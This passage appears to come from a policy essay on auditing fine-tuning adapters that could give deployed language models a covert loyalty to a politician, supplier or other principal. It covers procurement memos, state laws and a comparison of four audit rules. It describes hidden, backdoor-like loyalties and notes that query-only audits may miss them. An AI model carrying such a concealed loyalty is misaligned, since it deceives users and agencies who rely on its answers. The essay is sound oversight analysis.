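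Under one of the memo's two principles, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompted them or can readily see them. A secret loyalty to a politician would break this rule. A secret loyalty to a software supplier probably wouldn't, though it might conflict with the other principle, truthfulness.

These are contract terms and disclosures, and no independent auditor has to verify them. Under the memo, agencies should also avoid, where practicable, requiring suppliers to hand over sensitive technical data such as weights, so an agency could learn that an adapter exists without being able to examine it. The memo doesn't bind national security systems, where an adapter with a covert loyalty could do some of the worst damage.

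Agencies are now writing these principles into their own rules. The Department of Energy (2026) did so in May 2026, covering the integration and use of AI as well as its purchase. The General Services Administration (2026), which manages purchasing for much of the government, published a draft contract clause for comment on 17 June 2026, before deciding whether to start formal rulemaking. The clause concerns the protection of government data, but its structure would suit a rule on adapters. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the clause's duties would pass down the supply chain to integrators and service providers that have no contract with the government. These are among the companies most likely to attach an adapter.

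### Should every deployed configuration be audited?

The main argument for auditing every configuration is that an audit of the base model can't rule out a loyalty in an adapter. Waiting for complaints works badly because users aren't meant to notice a covert loyalty. A universal rule would also stop companies from avoiding scrutiny by classifying an adapter as minor.

The most obvious objection to requiring audits is their cost. By the earlier estimate, auditing a thousand adapters separately would take 50 million conversations, and auditing combinations of them would take more. Auditors are also scarce, as California's lawmakers recognised when they planned to wait until 2030 before requiring audits. The burden would fall partly on small firms that only want to improve their help desks. Banerjee and Aarne limit their policy proposals to the most advanced models, partly to spare smaller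 developers such costs. That limit is reasonable for training runs, but a small company's adapter on a frontier model can use all of that model's abilities.

Confidentiality is a harder problem, because checking the training data is one of the better ways to find a loyalty, but the customer may be unable to share data such as hospital records or bank correspondence. The Illinois law partly addresses this by letting the developer require auditors to work on its premises, limit their notes and keep what they see secret. An auditor could also compare the adapter with its base model without seeing the training data, though the adapter itself may reveal some of that data.

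The most serious objection to requiring audits is that they might not work. Auditors who only question the served model will probably miss a narrow loyalty, and a legal requirement would then produce many certificates that reassure people without good reason. A rule that required fewer audits but gave auditors the adapter file, the base model and, where possible, the training data would do more good.

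The table compares four possible rules for a host with 1,000 adapters, assuming that 50 of them serve sensitive users.

| Rule | Full audits a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Audit every adapter | At least 1,000 | High cost encourages shallow audits |
| Audit by risk tier | 50 | Misses adapters in the wrong tier |
| Audit a random 5% | 50 | Misses any particular adapter 95% of the time |
| Keep an inventory only | 0 | Reveals nothing about what adapters do |

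Regulators would do better to set risk tiers by who relies on an adapter's answers and what the model can do than by traffic. A few busy adapters can account for most requests, but a principal interested in one ministry needs very little traffic. The top tier would include adapters for public bodies, banks and hospitals, along with any whose model can send messages or spend money.

Random audits work better against people who supply many adapters. If a contractor had delivered 20 adapters with covert loyalties to the host, a year's 5% sample would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one, although the auditor would still have to recognise the loyalty.

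An inventory is the least burdensome option, and the others depend on it because nobody can sort or sample adapters without a list of them. Besides the details in a registry of approved adapters, each entry could give the adapter's maker and purpose, and the dates when the host loaded and removed it. The host already handles most of this information. A dishonest host could leave an adapter out, so the list would need to be backed by technical evidence of which adapter ran. An omission would then be a clear breach that a regulator could punish without having to prove a covert loyalty. The duty should fall on the host, because the developer of an open model can't know who has adapted it, and the person reading the answers can't see that there is an adapter.
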